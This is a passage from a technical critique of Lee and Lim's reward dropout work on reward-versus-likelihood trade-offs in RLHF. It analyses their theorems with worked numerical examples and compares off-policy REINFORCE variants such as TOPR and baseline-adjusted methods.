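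Z is an average of exp(r(y)), so if rewards are non-negative, Z = 1 only when every response the reference model can write has zero reward. The preprint restricts rewards to between 0 and 1, so its bound fails in any case of interest. For example, the reference model violates the bound because its divergence from itself is zero but its reward is usually positive. At the optimum of the three-response example, the reward is 0.731 and the divergence is 0.111, and the difference of 0.620 is the ln Z that the bound omits.

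Lee and Lim nearly avoid this in the preprint's appendix, where they add a Lagrange multiplier to keep the probabilities summing to one and obtain the right normalising constant. They then point out that the constant disappears if the multiplier equals 1, but the constraint fixes the multiplier at 1 − ln Z, which is 0.380 in the example. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) contains the same derivation but keeps the multiplier, which gives a constant shared by all responses.

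Lee and Lim derive a law of Pareto optimality from the bound: r(y) = −ln π_ref(y) for every response that the optimal policy generates. One of their two proofs assumes that the optimal policy has no entropy, although the objective rewards entropy and the optimum in the example has an entropy of 0.769. The other proof discards ln π(y) as irrelevant. Combined with their formula for the optimum, π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)), the law would give every response that the policy generates a probability of 1, which is possible only if there is just one such response.

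The 2024 paper drops the bound and this law. The missing constant survives as the zero in Theorem 4.1.

### A positive score for every response

Lee and Lim motivate their next theorem with plots that have a response's reward on one axis and its reference probability on the other. Each curve joins the points where the weight is zero for a given π(y). One path across the curves starts at a reward of −2 and a reference probability of 0.07 and ends at 0.5 for both. π(y) rises from about 0.01 to 0.82 along this path, and they interpret this as a Pareto improvement. But the reward model and the reference model are frozen, so training cannot move a response on the plot. The path leads from one response to another, whereas their definition of Pareto improvement concerns averages over everything a policy writes.

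Theorem 4.2 then gives what they call a necessary condition for Pareto improvement:

r(y) + ln π_ref(y) > 0 for every response.

In the proof, Lee and Lim suppose that the weight is positive, meaning that r(y) + ln π_ref(y) exceeds ln π(y). Since ln π(y) is never above zero, this holds whenever r(y) + ln π_ref(y) is positive. The proof therefore shows that the condition is sufficient for positive weights, but not that a Pareto improvement requires positive weights or that positive weights produce one. To connect the two, Lee and Lim write that a positive weight makes the gradient greater than zero, but a gradient is a vector with one entry per parameter and has no overall sign.

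The three-response example shows that the condition is neither necessary nor sufficient for a Pareto improvement. Training from the reference model to the optimum raises both reward and sample likelihood, even though r + ln π_ref is −1.386 for B and C. At the peaked start, where the policy answers A 98% of the time, all three weights are positive, but training from there lowers both reward and likelihood.

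The condition is not sufficient either. Adding 100 to every reward makes r + ln π_ref at least 98.6 for all three responses, but it changes neither the optimal policy nor the average gradient. The constant acts as a baseline, which cancels on-policy, as *KL for a KL* (2026) also proves. A run from the peaked start would therefore still end in the same joint fall in reward and likelihood.

The preprint also gives a weaker condition, which requires only that the average of r + ln π_ref over the policy's responses be positive. Lee and Lim argue that this guarantees improvement because it is incompatible with π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)), their formula for the optimum. But differing from the optimum does not mean that a policy will move closer to it on both goals. The average is 0.273 at the peaked start, which satisfies the condition, and −0.149 at the optimum.

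Real text would almost never satisfy the condition for every response. With rewards of at most 1, a response needs a reference probability above 1/e (about 0.37), so at most two responses to a prompt can qualify. A 30-token response whose tokens each have a probability of 0.1 would need a reward above 69. In practice, Lee and Lim keep the top-scoring part of each batch, a relative cut-off that is quite different from the theorem's rule.

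### The entropy explanation

In Lee and Lim's explanation of the joint fall, the policy lowers its own probabilities because a lower π(y) increases the entropy reward, −ln π(y). Their stopping condition then requires r + ln π_ref to fall by as much as the entropy reward rises.

This step applies a condition for the end of training to the whole run. If the weights were all zero from the beginning, the policy would never change. While the policy is changing, the terms do not have to offset each other. From the peaked start to the optimum, entropy gains more than reward and sample likelihood lose. From the uniform start, entropy loses 0.33 and the other two gain 0.67. In both cases, J rises by the difference.

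A policy also cannot lower the probability of every response, since the probabilities sum to one. Lowering some raises others, and entropy rises only if the probabilities become more even. So the explanation could work only for a policy whose entropy can still rise.

Lee and Lim saw reward and likelihood fall together mostly in randomly initialised networks, which have little room for entropy to rise because their policies are close to uniform. An exactly uniform policy already has the maximum entropy. GPT-2, the model family they trained from random parameters, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so its entropy cannot exceed ln 50,257, or about 10.82 nats per token (nats measure entropy using natural logarithms). For untrained models, *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) derives an approximate average loss of ln V + s²/2, where V is the vocabulary size and s² is the variance of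 the logits, the raw scores that the softmax converts into probabilities. The same approximation gives an entropy of ln V − s²/2.

*Pretraining and adapting a language model on a dependency-free stack* (2026) gives the standard settings for the smallest GPT-2, which has 768 channels and initial weights with a standard deviation of 0.02. If each channel has a variance of about 1 after the final normalisation, s² is roughly 768 · 0.02² = 0.31. The entropy is then about 10.67 nats per token, which is 98.6% of the maximum and 0.15 nats below it. *Exemplars in Disguise* (2026) reports a similar measurement of 98.3% at the first saved checkpoint of an OPT model with 125 million parameters and a vocabulary of 8,192.

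Over a 30-token response, 0.15 nats per token adds up to 4.6, which at λ = 1 could in principle make up for the loss of a whole reward point. But it could make up for only a small relative drop in sample likelihood. Sample likelihood is never above −H(π), because the divergence is never negative, so for this network it starts at −320 or below, and entropy could offset at most 1.4% of that. Optimizing the objective should also raise sample likelihood a great deal, because the optimum at λ = 1 resembles the reference model, a trained language model with far less entropy than a random network.

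Lee and Lim's comparison also fits poorly with their explanation. They found that reward and likelihood fell together less often when the policy started from a pretrained model, and they suggest that earlier RLHF work avoided the problem unintentionally by starting that way. But a pretrained model has much more entropy to gain than a random one, so if the entropy term were the cause, we would expect joint falls mainly from pretrained starts.

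None of this casts doubt on the declines Lee and Lim observed. Their runs used samples from the reference model, so the on-policy objective did not fully describe what they trained.

### Efficient policies and the limits of the guarantee

Lee and Lim are right that an optimal policy need not be Pareto-efficient. In the three-response example, a policy that always answers A has a reward of 1 and a sample likelihood of −0.693, both higher than the optimal policy's 0.731 and −0.880. The always-A policy has a lower J (0.307 against 0.620) because it has no entropy.

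Efficiency on these two goals is an odd aim for a language model. Both averages are linear in the policy's probabilities, so an efficient policy uses only the responses that maximise some weighted sum of reward and log-probability. Barring ties, that means at most two responses to a prompt. In the example with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, an efficient policy never gives response B, because an even mix of A and C has the same expected reward and a slightly higher sample likelihood (−1.15 against −1.20). If variety counts as a third goal, the optimum is efficient, because it maximises the sum of the three terms and so no other policy can be better on one without being worse on another.

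Lee and Lim fix λ at 1 for convenience and leave other values to future work, which is one of two limits they acknowledge. This penalty is strong if rewards lie between 0 and 1, because the optimal policy can then change the odds between two responses by at most a factor of e. If the reference model writes positive and negative reviews equally often, and positive ones earn 1 and negative ones 0, the optimal policy writes positive reviews 73% of the time. Changing λ would not repair the theorems, because they would still be missing a constant, λ · ln Z instead of ln Z.

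The other limit is that Lee and Lim's method, reward dropout, is not guaranteed to reach a Pareto-efficient policy. They claim that its updates are guaranteed to go in the direction of a Pareto improvement, but that guarantee depends on Theorem 4.2 and fails with it. Probably few developers would want a guarantee of reaching efficiency, because a policy that reached it would have lost nearly all its variety.

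## Lee and Lim's experiments and reward dropout

Lee and Lim (2023) introduced reward dropout in an earlier preprint, *A Bi-objective Perspective on Controllable Language Models*, as a way to improve off-policy training. Seven weeks later they retitled the preprint without the word "off-policy", but the reference model still generated the training samples, as it did in the 2024 paper's main experiments.

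### How reward dropout works

In the 2024 version, Lee and Lim describe a training step that runs as follows:

1. The reference model completes a batch of short text openings.
2. The reward model gives each text a reward r(y), and the reference model supplies its log-probability. The sum, r(y) + ln π_ref(y), is the text's score.
3. Every score below the batch's γ quantile becomes zero. At γ = 0.8, the lowest-scoring 80% of texts drop out.
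4. The optimiser multiplies each text's ∇ln π(y) by its score and updates the policy. Texts with a score of zero contribute nothing.

The score leaves out −ln π(y), the part of the sample weight that comes from the entropy term.

What this procedure does depends heavily on the scale of ln π_ref(y), which Lee and Lim leave unclear. Consider an invented batch of five texts, each 30 tokens long, with γ = 0.8, so that only one text survives:

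| Text | Reward | Average ln π_ref per token | Score using the average | Score using the whole text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | −0.6 | 0.35 | −17.05 |
| 2 | 0.90 | −1.1 | −0.20 | −32.10 |
| 3 | 0.40 | −0.3 | 0.10 | −8.60 |
| 4 | 0.20 | −0.5 | −0.30 | −14.80 |
| 5 | 0.05 | −0.2 | −0.15 | −5.95 |

With the per-token average, text 1 survives. It has the highest reward, and its positive weight makes it more likely. But the objective contains the log-probability of the whole text, and on that scale the texts differ much more in likelihood than in reward, so text 5 survives instead. It has the lowest reward, and its negative weight makes it less likely. This seems unlikely to have produced the gains that Lee and Lim report, so they probably rescaled the likelihood or selected texts by reward alone. They did select by reward alone in the preprint and for one of their appendix plots.

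Lee and Lim also treat the importance ratio inconsistently. They include it when they derive the off-policy gradient and mention clipping it in their training settings, but they omit it from their pseudocode. The pseudocode in their preprint instead has ∇π(y) where one would expect ∇ln π(y). Since ∇π(y) = π(y) · ∇ln π(y), this supplies the numerator of the ratio without the denominator.

### Results on sentiment and news topics

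In their main 2024 experiments, Lee and Lim used OPT-6.7B, a Meta model with 6.7 billion parameters, as the reference. The policies ranged from GPT2-124M to OPT-6.7B itself. A reward model built on BERT, an older network often used to classify text, scored one attribute at a time, either positive or negative sentiment, with data from Yelp reviews, or one of four topics from the AG_News collection of news articles. Training lasted five epochs on texts of 30 tokens, sampled at a temperature of 0.4. These are small models, and Lee and Lim list tests on much larger ones as future work.

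The low temperature raises each token's probability to the power of 2.5 and rescales, so a choice with probabilities of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 becomes 0.74, 0.13 and 0.13. In this example, the average log-probability under the reference model rises from −1.04 to −0.87. A policy that only learned to copy such samples would therefore write text with a higher sample likelihood than the reference model's ordinary output, regardless of reward. This could account for some of the rise in likelihood during training, but not for differences between runs that used the same samples.

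For negative sentiment, the sum of the reward and likelihood measures was 0.644 without dropout and 0.938 with quantile dropout at γ = 0.8. Lee and Lim also tried random dropout, which sets a random share of the scores to zero. At γ = 0.8, the sum was 0.618, slightly worse than without dropout.

Random dropout is a useful control because zeroing 80% of the scores at random shrinks the average update to a fifth of its size but leaves its direction unchanged. It produced no consistent gain, even though these runs also left out the entropy term, −ln π(y), if they used the same score as the quantile runs. So the choice of samples seems to matter more than removing the entropy term.

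The sums are weaker evidence of a Pareto improvement, which requires both reward and likelihood to rise. A sum could gain 0.294 because reward rose by 0.400 while likelihood fell by 0.106. The unknown scale of the likelihood also matters. If each token in a 30-token text has a probability of 0.5, the whole text has a probability of about one in a billion. If Lee and Lim added whole-text probabilities like this one, the sum of 0.938 is almost entirely reward. If they added a per-token average, likelihood may make up much of it.

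Gains on positive sentiment were less consistent, which Lee and Lim attribute to interpolated labels in the data. OPT-6.7B was an exception, with the largest gap of any policy between training with and without dropout. Dropout lowered the sum for GPT2-774M on business news, from 0.853 to 0.843, and for XGLM-1.7B on science and technology news, from 0.714 to 0.712.

The results are tiny, but Lee and Lim suspect catastrophic forgetting, in which new training erases earlier abilities. They add in a footnote that reward and likelihood both declined steadily from the start of training. The footnote appears to describe the runs with dropout. If so, reward and likelihood fell together in runs whose weights had no entropy term, which makes it hard to blame that term.

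Lee and Lim also conclude that reward dropout works at different model sizes. However, they trained only the last layer of the models with around a billion parameters or more, because even that took about 75 GB of GPU memory. The smallest policy, GPT2-124M, gave the best results. Lee and Lim suggest that updating many small layers works better than updating one large layer. This is plausible, but their comparison mixes the effect of size with the effect of freezing most of the network.

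### Text quality and harmlessness

Lee and Lim checked the quality of the text by measuring its overlap with reference texts. For negative sentiment, dropout raised BLEU from 0.106 to 0.143 and METEOR from 0.216 to 0.241, but lowered ROUGE-2, which counts shared word pairs, from 0.216 to 0.181. Positive sentiment and all four topics followed the same pattern. Lee and Lim take the METEOR gain as a sign of more diverse expression, but METEOR measures how well a text matches a reference, so it can't replace a measurement of the policy's entropy.

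Lee and Lim also examined whether training on a few selected texts helps with the texts that drop out. For one batch of negative-sentiment samples, they plotted which texts were in the top fifth by reward and which in the top fifth by probability under the policy. The high-probability group changed over the epochs and included texts that had dropped out. They conclude that the improvement generalises, since all texts share the same parameters. That is reasonable to expect, but a fifth of the batch is always in the top fifth, even if the policy gets worse. The plot also tracks the probability of fixed texts, whereas a Pareto improvement concerns the texts the policy writes.

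Reward dropout had only a small benefit on Anthropic's harmlessness data, which consists of conversations where people try to get harmful answers from a model. Lee and Lim compared PPO with and without dropout, using models of 1 to 7 billion parameters and a reward model fine-tuned from Llama-3.1-8B. Dropout slightly raised reward and METEOR, but not BLEU or ROUGE-L. They suggest that the reward model often missed subtle harm, and they call the method's dependence on the reward model a key challenge. The sample answers they print are little help in comparing the methods, because each combination of model and method answers a different prompt.

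The same comparison included direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward. Lee and Lim propose combining DPO with reward dropout to make models less vulnerable to such prompts. But they note that reward dropout cannot be applied to DPO because it has no explicit rewards to drop.

### The runs that showed a joint fall

Most of the evidence that reward and likelihood can fall together comes from a single set of plots, in which GPT2-124M was both the policy and the reference model. When the policy started from random parameters, both fell without reward dropout and rose with it, at γ = 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95. When it started from pretrained parameters, they fell together less often, but still did for negative sentiment.

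The labels on these plots show that the two kinds of run differed in more than the selection of samples:

| Samples used | Weight includes −ln π(y) | Weight omits −ln π(y) |
|---|---|---|
| All | Both fell | Not in the plots |
| Top 20%, 10% or 5% | Not in the plots | Both rose |

*Outcomes from random parameters.*

Lee and Lim attribute the difference to the entropy term, but sample selection could explain it equally well, or the two changes could work only together. Testing either change alone would help distinguish these explanations.

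The plots also show only reward and likelihood. If the policy were giving up both to gain entropy, its entropy would have to rise as they fell. Plotting entropy would have tested this directly. The test would have been demanding for a randomly initialised network, because its entropy starts near the maximum and has little room to rise from there.

The pretrained run on negative sentiment is evidence against the entropy explanation. If the policy started with the same pretrained parameters as the reference model, the inequality for runs that start from the reference model applies, so reward could fall below its initial value only if J, which includes the entropy term, fell too. If reward did end below its initial value, and the plotted averages reflect texts the policy generated at ordinary temperature, the training algorithm failed to optimise the objective.

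Lee and Lim are most impressed by the runs from random parameters, where they say reward dropout saves the effort of pretraining the policy. But those runs still needed a pretrained model of the same size as the policy, GPT2-124M, to write the samples. The random network learned from the text GPT2-124M wrote, much as in distillation, where one model learns to imitate another.

### The preprint's runs without an entropy term

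According to the pseudocode, Lee and Lim's experiments in the 2023 preprint used the reward alone as the weight, both with and without dropout. This comparison is cleaner in one respect than the one in the later experiments, because it does not involve the entropy term. The reward was a classifier's probability, between 0 and 1, that the text had the desired attribute.

GPT-2 was the reference model and, in the main experiments, also the starting point for the policy. Training ran for 20 epochs on texts of 15 tokens, in batches of 256. At γ = 0.95, only about 13 texts in each batch affected the update. With ordinary sampling from the reference model, the average rewards at the end of training were:

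| Dataset | No dropout | Random, γ = 0.95 | Quantile, γ = 0.80 | Quantile, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.660 | 0.654 | 0.821 | 0.854 |
| Politeness | 0.896 | 0.903 | 0.933 | 0.971 |
| Toxicity | 0.706 | 0.707 | 0.741 | 0.785 |
| Emotion | 0.103 | 0.089 | 0.141 | 0.192 |
| Topic | 0.489 | 0.492 | 0.607 | 0.777 |

Lee and Lim tested three dropout rates and three ways of sampling from the reference model on each of the five datasets. Quantile dropout beat no dropout in all 45 comparisons. Random dropout beat no dropout in only 8 of 15 comparisons with ordinary sampling, about what chance would give. With greedy decoding, in which the reference model always picks the most probable token, random dropout was better in all 15, but usually by a small margin. Selecting high-reward samples therefore raises reward even when there is no entropy term to remove.

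These averages cover only reward. Lee and Lim also plotted both reward and likelihood for a policy they trained to write about sports. When the policy started from random parameters, both measures rose at first, then reward fell while likelihood kept rising. The plot includes a run without dropout, and Lee and Lim describe no exception for it. A random start is therefore not enough to make both measures fall from the outset.

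Lee and Lim attribute the later loss of reward to the policy reaching their upper bound on reward. That bound omits ln Z, so it cannot explain why reward starts to fall. They also treat the rising sum of reward and likelihood as proof of a Pareto improvement, even though their own plot shows that one can fall while the other rises.

In the preprint, the weight without dropout was r(y), which is never negative. In the 2024 paper, it was r(y) + ln π_ref(y) − ln π(y), which can be negative. This change is a promising clue to why reward and likelihood fell together, but the two sets of runs also differed in text length and number of epochs, so comparing them is not a controlled experiment.

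The preprint also compares models with 117 to 774 million parameters on two news topics. Higher dropout rates gave better results in seven of eight cases. Larger models tended to get more reward, the opposite of the later result with mostly frozen models. XGLM was the exception to both patterns, and Lee and Lim think multilingual pretraining may have hurt its performance.

In a 55-question survey of 17 people, fewer than half of the answers were correct when respondents had to tell generated text from real text. More than 70% of respondents labelled the sentiment and topic of generated texts correctly. That suggests the policies had learned the attributes, but the survey covered only the best dropout setting, so it cannot show that dropout improved the text. The printed samples are uneven. One positive example reads, "The chicken is so delicious, it's a big one." That sentence and several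 others from the preprint reappear in the 2024 paper, so they probably reveal little about the later runs.

### Code and replication

Lee and Lim's preprint links to an anonymous GitHub repository. Code from the preprint's experiments could clarify how they computed the plotted likelihood, but it would not necessarily determine the scale used in the 2024 paper, because the preprint's weights did not include ln π_ref(y). The 2024 paper does not link to code for its own experiments.

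No published work seems to have replicated either the joint fall or the benefit of reward dropout. The original test used a model with only 124 million parameters, so repeating it would take little compute. A replication would need to include the two missing combinations of weight and selection, report the scale of the likelihood, and record reward, sample likelihood and entropy separately.

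## Negative weights on samples from another model

Lee and Lim trained on texts from the reference model, and their pseudocode weights each text by its score, r(y) + ln π_ref(y), with no importance ratio. A text can have a negative score even if its reward is high. Negative scores would do no harm on average if the texts were sampled from the policy being trained, because only differences between weights would matter. But with texts from the reference model, they can push the policy away from everything that model writes.

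### Why the push does not fade

Suppose again that the network has one logit per response. If the samples come from a fixed model μ and there is no importance ratio, the average update to the logit of response y is

μ(y) · w(y) − W · π(y),

where W is the average weight over samples from μ. On-policy, μ equals π and the update becomes π(y) · (w(y) − W), which shrinks as the response becomes rarer.

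If μ is fixed, a response that makes up a tenth of the samples stays at a tenth, however rare it becomes under the policy. If its weight is −1, its logit drops by about 0.1 per step at a step size of 1. After 100 steps, its odds relative to a response whose logit has not moved are about 22,000 times lower, and they keep falling.

Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, describe the same problem through the objective. REINFORCE is the basic policy-gradient method. With rewards of 1 for good responses and −1 for bad ones, using it on borrowed samples without a ratio maximises

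Σ_good μ(y) · ln π(y) − Σ_bad μ(y) · ln π(y).

The first sum is highest when the policy copies the good samples. The second part has no upper limit, because −ln π(y) grows without bound as π(y) approaches zero. Driving the probability of a single bad response toward zero therefore raises the objective indefinitely, whatever happens to the rest of the policy.

If the average weight W is negative, the update raises the logit of every response that is missing from the samples. Such a response has μ(y) = 0, so its logit changes by −W · π(y), which is positive and proportional to the response's current probability. When the reference model supplies the samples, the missing responses are mostly texts it would rarely write. Moving probability to them lowers the sample likelihood, and it also lowers the reward if they are worse than the sampled texts, as gibberish usually is.

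### Four responses and everything else

Consider four responses to one prompt, with λ = 1:

| Response | π_ref | Reward | r + ln π_ref | The same with 1 added to each reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.72 | 0.28 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.9 | −0.30 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.81 | 0.19 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.20 | −1.20 |

All four scores are negative even though every reward is positive. Adding 1 to each reward makes three of the scores positive, although it changes neither the optimal policy nor the average on-policy update.

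If these were the only possible responses, negative scores would do little damage. A policy that starts from the reference model and trains on the scores alone converges on B, which has the least negative score. Reward rises from 0.52 to 0.90 and sample likelihood from −1.28 to −1.20. The policy loses all variety, but reward and likelihood don't fall together, because the probability removed from A, C and D can only move to B.

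A real language model can write many other texts. Let a fifth response, E, stand for all of them together, with a reward of 0 and a reference probability of one in a million. Suppose the policy starts with a probability of 0.6 on E and 0.1 on each of the others. The average update to each logit is then:

| Response | Score alone | Score alone, rewards raised by 1 | Score minus ln π |
|---|---|---|---|
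| A | −0.211 | +0.089 | +0.480 |
| B | −0.015 | +0.185 | +0.445 |
| C | −0.086 | +0.014 | +0.144 |
| D | −0.144 | −0.144 | −0.144 |
| E | +0.456 | −0.144 | −0.926 |

When the weights use the score alone, all four sampled responses lose probability, including B, the best one. E gains probability, although it almost never appears in the samples. As training continues, the policy ends up writing only E. Its reward falls from 0.2 to 0 and its sample likelihood from −8.9 to −13.8, so the two can fall together without an entropy term in the weights.

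Adding 1 to every reward reverses the outcome. The average weight becomes positive and E loses probability, so the policy settles at about 30% A and 70% B, with a reward of 0.69 and a sample likelihood of −1.12.

### Three update rules that fit Lee and Lim's description

Lee and Lim describe the weight inconsistently across their equations, plot labels and pseudocode. At least three update rules fit some part of their description, and these rules behave very differently.

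**Full weight, no ratio.** The weight is r + ln π_ref − ln π, as in the plot label for the runs without reward dropout. This rule performs a least-squares fit, since

E_μ[w(y) · ∇ln π(y)] = −½ · ∇E_μ[(r(y) + ln π_ref(y) − ln π(y))²].

Training moves ln π(y) toward r(y) + ln π_ref(y) on the sampled texts. If the policy makes a response too rare, that response gets a large positive weight, which raises its probability again. At the start of the example, −ln π is 2.30 for each of the four sampled responses, so including it is equivalent to adding 2.30 to every reward. The −ln π term therefore prevents the joint fall in this example, although Lee and Lim blame it for that fall.

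The effect is far stronger in a real network. The smallest GPT-2 with random parameters gives a 26-token continuation a log-probability of around −281. If the reference model gives each token a probability of 0.5, it gives the same continuation a log-probability of about −18. The weight is then about +263 plus the reward, so training at first amounts to imitating the samples. Reward and sample likelihood should both rise.

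**Full weight with the ratio.** Lee and Lim derive this off-policy gradient, which on average equals the true gradient of the objective. From a random start, though, the ratio for the same continuation is about 10⁻¹¹⁴, which rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. Clipping the ratio at 1, as Lee and Lim did, limits large values but doesn't raise small ones, so reward and likelihood would barely move. If the policy instead starts as a copy of the reference model, the ratio is 1 and the earlier inequality applies, so reward should not drop below its initial value.

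The rule that uses the **score alone, with no ratio**, is the pseudocode with reward dropout switched off. Of the three rules, only this one makes reward and likelihood both fall in the example.

It is unclear from the paper which rule Lee and Lim ran. The plot label suggests a full weight, but neither full-weight rule predicts the fall they saw from random parameters. In the runs with dropout, reward and likelihood rose from a random start. That would be nearly impossible with a ratio over whole texts, so those runs probably did not use one. A ratio computed token by token would be about 0.00004, which is small but usable.

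Negative weights could also explain why reward dropout helped. If Lee and Lim rescaled the log-probabilities so that the best scores were positive while the average was negative, dropout would have removed the negative weights, and the model would have learned to imitate the best texts. This is a guess, but a short rerun that logs the average weight could test it.

The score-only rule also doesn't fully explain a large fall in a random network. Such a network gives almost no probability to texts like the reference model's, so it has far less probability to lose than the policy in the example, which starts with 40% on them. For the fall to be large, lowering the probability of the sampled texts would have to change how the network writes in general, perhaps by shifting it from common words to rare ones. This is plausible because the same parameters determine the probability of every text.

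The sampling temperature may matter when the policy starts from a pretrained model. At Lee and Lim's temperature of 0.4, the reference model would generate A, B, C and D with probabilities of 0.59, 0.29, 0.10 and 0.02. A policy that starts at the ordinary reference probabilities is then trained on A more often than it generates A, and the score-only rule lowers A's probability the most. Sample likelihood falls at first, while reward rises because A is a poor answer. In longer texts, log-probabilities can be much larger in magnitude than a reward between 0 and 1, so the rule would lower A's probability almost as much if A were a good answer, and reward could fall too.

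### How a baseline pulls or pushes

Le Roux and colleagues' Proposition 3.1 shows what subtracting a baseline b from every reward does when the samples come from μ and there is no ratio. Up to a constant, REINFORCE then minimises

R⁺ · KL(μ⁺‖π) − R⁻ · KL(μ⁻‖π) − b · KL(μ‖π).

Here μ⁺ is the distribution of samples with positive rewards, weighted by reward, and μ⁻ is the same for samples with negative rewards. R⁺ and R⁻ are the average sizes of those rewards, counting all other samples as zero. The first term pulls the policy toward the good samples and the second pushes it away from the bad ones. The third pulls the policy toward the sampling model as a whole if the baseline b is negative, and pushes it away if b is positive. If ln π_ref is around −18 for every text, using the score r + ln π_ref as the weight has a similar effect to a large positive baseline.

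In *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025) work out where such training ends for a network with one logit per response. The result depends on whether the baseline subtracted from each reward is below the average reward of the samples. If it is, training reaches the same end point from any start, and the new policy earns at least as much reward as the sampling model. If the baseline equals or exceeds the average, that guarantee no longer holds, and the policy typically ends up giving a single response. When the baseline exceeds the average, which response remains depends on the start, so the score-only rule in the example leads to B from one start and to E from another.

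The first test of this was a simulated choice among 100 options with random rewards between 0 and 1. The sampling model's average reward was about 0.54. As the baseline rose toward 0.54, the trained policy's average reward increased but it kept fewer options, and at 0.54 the number of options dropped abruptly to one. Repeating the procedure for 40 rounds, with each trained policy supplying the next round's samples, could not undo this loss, because a policy that has dropped the best option never samples it again.

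Arnal and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. Correct answers earned a reward of 1 and wrong ones −1, and they replaced the model that generated the samples with the current policy only every 250 steps. When the baseline equaled each prompt's average reward, all seven Llama runs collapsed. Lowering the baseline by 0.1 made training much more stable, while raising it above the average made the collapse come sooner. Entropy fell as accuracy collapsed, so these models had become repetitive. That fits the theory, but it also means a policy can lose reward in off-policy training without becoming more random. Because the experiments tracked accuracy and entropy, it is unclear whether the reference model would have assigned the collapsed output a low probability.

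A lower baseline works partly by making training more like imitation. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) separates Arnal and colleagues' loss into ordinary REINFORCE and a term that trains the policy to copy responses from an older version of itself. In an outside comparison, *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) found that Arnal and colleagues' method had a modest advantage over GRPO, a common algorithm that compares each response with others to the same prompt. The method averaged 48.4 across seven mathematics benchmarks, against 46.4 for GRPO, but did better on only four of them and worse on the other three.

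When the weight includes a KL penalty, all responses have the same weight at the optimal policy, and this weight is exactly the right baseline. It equals λ · ln Z, or 0.578 for the four responses. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026) proves that, unless the update includes a ratio over whole responses (up to a constant factor), the optimal policy is a resting point of off-policy training only if the baseline there equals this shared weight.

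The full-weight rule without a ratio has a baseline of zero, which is too low, so its end point lies between the reference model and the optimum:

| | A | B | C | D | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.520 |
| Full weight, no ratio | 0.317 | 0.374 | 0.235 | 0.074 | 0.595 |
| Optimum | 0.274 | 0.414 | 0.250 | 0.062 | 0.634 |

Subtracting the samples' average weight gives the right baseline automatically, because at the optimum the average equals the shared constant. But this also makes W zero, so the logits of unsampled responses stop changing. A policy that starts with 60% on E would divide the remaining probability among A, B, C and D in the right proportions but still write E 55% of the time. Cao and colleagues' guarantee for this baseline therefore requires the samples to cover everything the trained policies might write. A slightly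 lower baseline relaxes that requirement, because it adds a pull toward the sampled texts.

### Tapering the negative weights

Le Roux and colleagues wanted to keep learning from bad samples without the endless push. Their method, TOPR, treats the two signs differently:

- A sample with a positive reward keeps its full weight, with no ratio. Training can therefore still raise a good response that the policy has made very rare.
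- For a sample with a negative reward, the weight is multiplied by π(y)/μ(y), capped at 1. The push fades as the response becomes rare, much as it would on-policy.

If a policy now generates a bad response a hundredth as often as μ did, the response's original weight is multiplied by 1/100. Le Roux and colleagues prove that this scaling makes the objective bounded above. They also prove that setting any fixed minimum above zero on the multiplier makes the objective unbounded again when some rewards are negative.

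The TOPR experiments used Llama 3 8B and two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K (grade school) and MATH. The model generated 16 solutions to each GSM8K training problem and 32 to each MATH problem, then trained on them once, with rewards of 1 and −1 and no KL penalty. On GSM8K, plain REINFORCE improved at first, then collapsed as the policy moved away from the model that had generated the samples. By the end, most of its answers lacked the required phrase "The answer is". PPO stalled because its clipping soon switched off the gradient for most samples. DPO did better but stayed well below TOPR. On MATH, TOPR almost doubled the base model's accuracy.

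The collapse of plain REINFORCE is the closest published parallel to the score-only example, because the policy's reward fell and it began to produce malformed text. This text probably also had low probability under the original model, but the experiments did not measure that.

Discarding the bad samples was also stable but gave substantially lower accuracy on GSM8K. The best results came when good samples carried only about 10–20% of the total weight. If half the samples are good, that share requires a baseline of 0.6 to 0.8, well above the average reward of 0. Arnal and colleagues recommend a baseline slightly below the average. The two results are compatible because only TOPR's negative weights fade.

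Applying an ordinary importance ratio to every sample also makes negative weights fade. In Le Roux and colleagues' default setting, this matched TOPR's performance, but it relied on a tight limit on the size of each update. When they loosened that limit and used training data with 60% bad samples, the ordinary ratio raised the share of malformed answers from 12% before training to 31%, while TOPR still improved on the base model. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) likewise links collapse to high-variance updates dominated by a few samples, in a run where Qwen2.5-7B trained on samples ten steps out of date. Old samples can therefore ruin a run through high variance as well as through negative weights.

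Tapering would not fix the score-only rule. In the five-response example every weight is negative, so the tapered objective is close to its maximum of zero when the policy writes none of A, B, C and D. The policy would still drift to E, only more slowly. TOPR assumes that good responses have positive weights and bad ones have negative weights.

### When training on mistakes alone works

Negative weights can be useful when the samples are fresh. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH using only its wrong answers, each with a reward of −1. Every weight was negative, as in the score-only example, but the model improved. The table gives the percentage of test problems with at least one correct answer in 1 attempt or in 256:

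| Training | 1 attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 63.2 | 96.9 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 |
| PPO, both kinds | 76.6 | 96.3 |

Training on correct answers alone made the model's outputs less varied, and the model solved fewer problems in 256 attempts than it had before training. Training on wrong answers alone kept entropy close to the base model's. Training on both, with the positive rewards scaled down to a tenth, matched PPO with one attempt and solved 96.7% of problems with 256.

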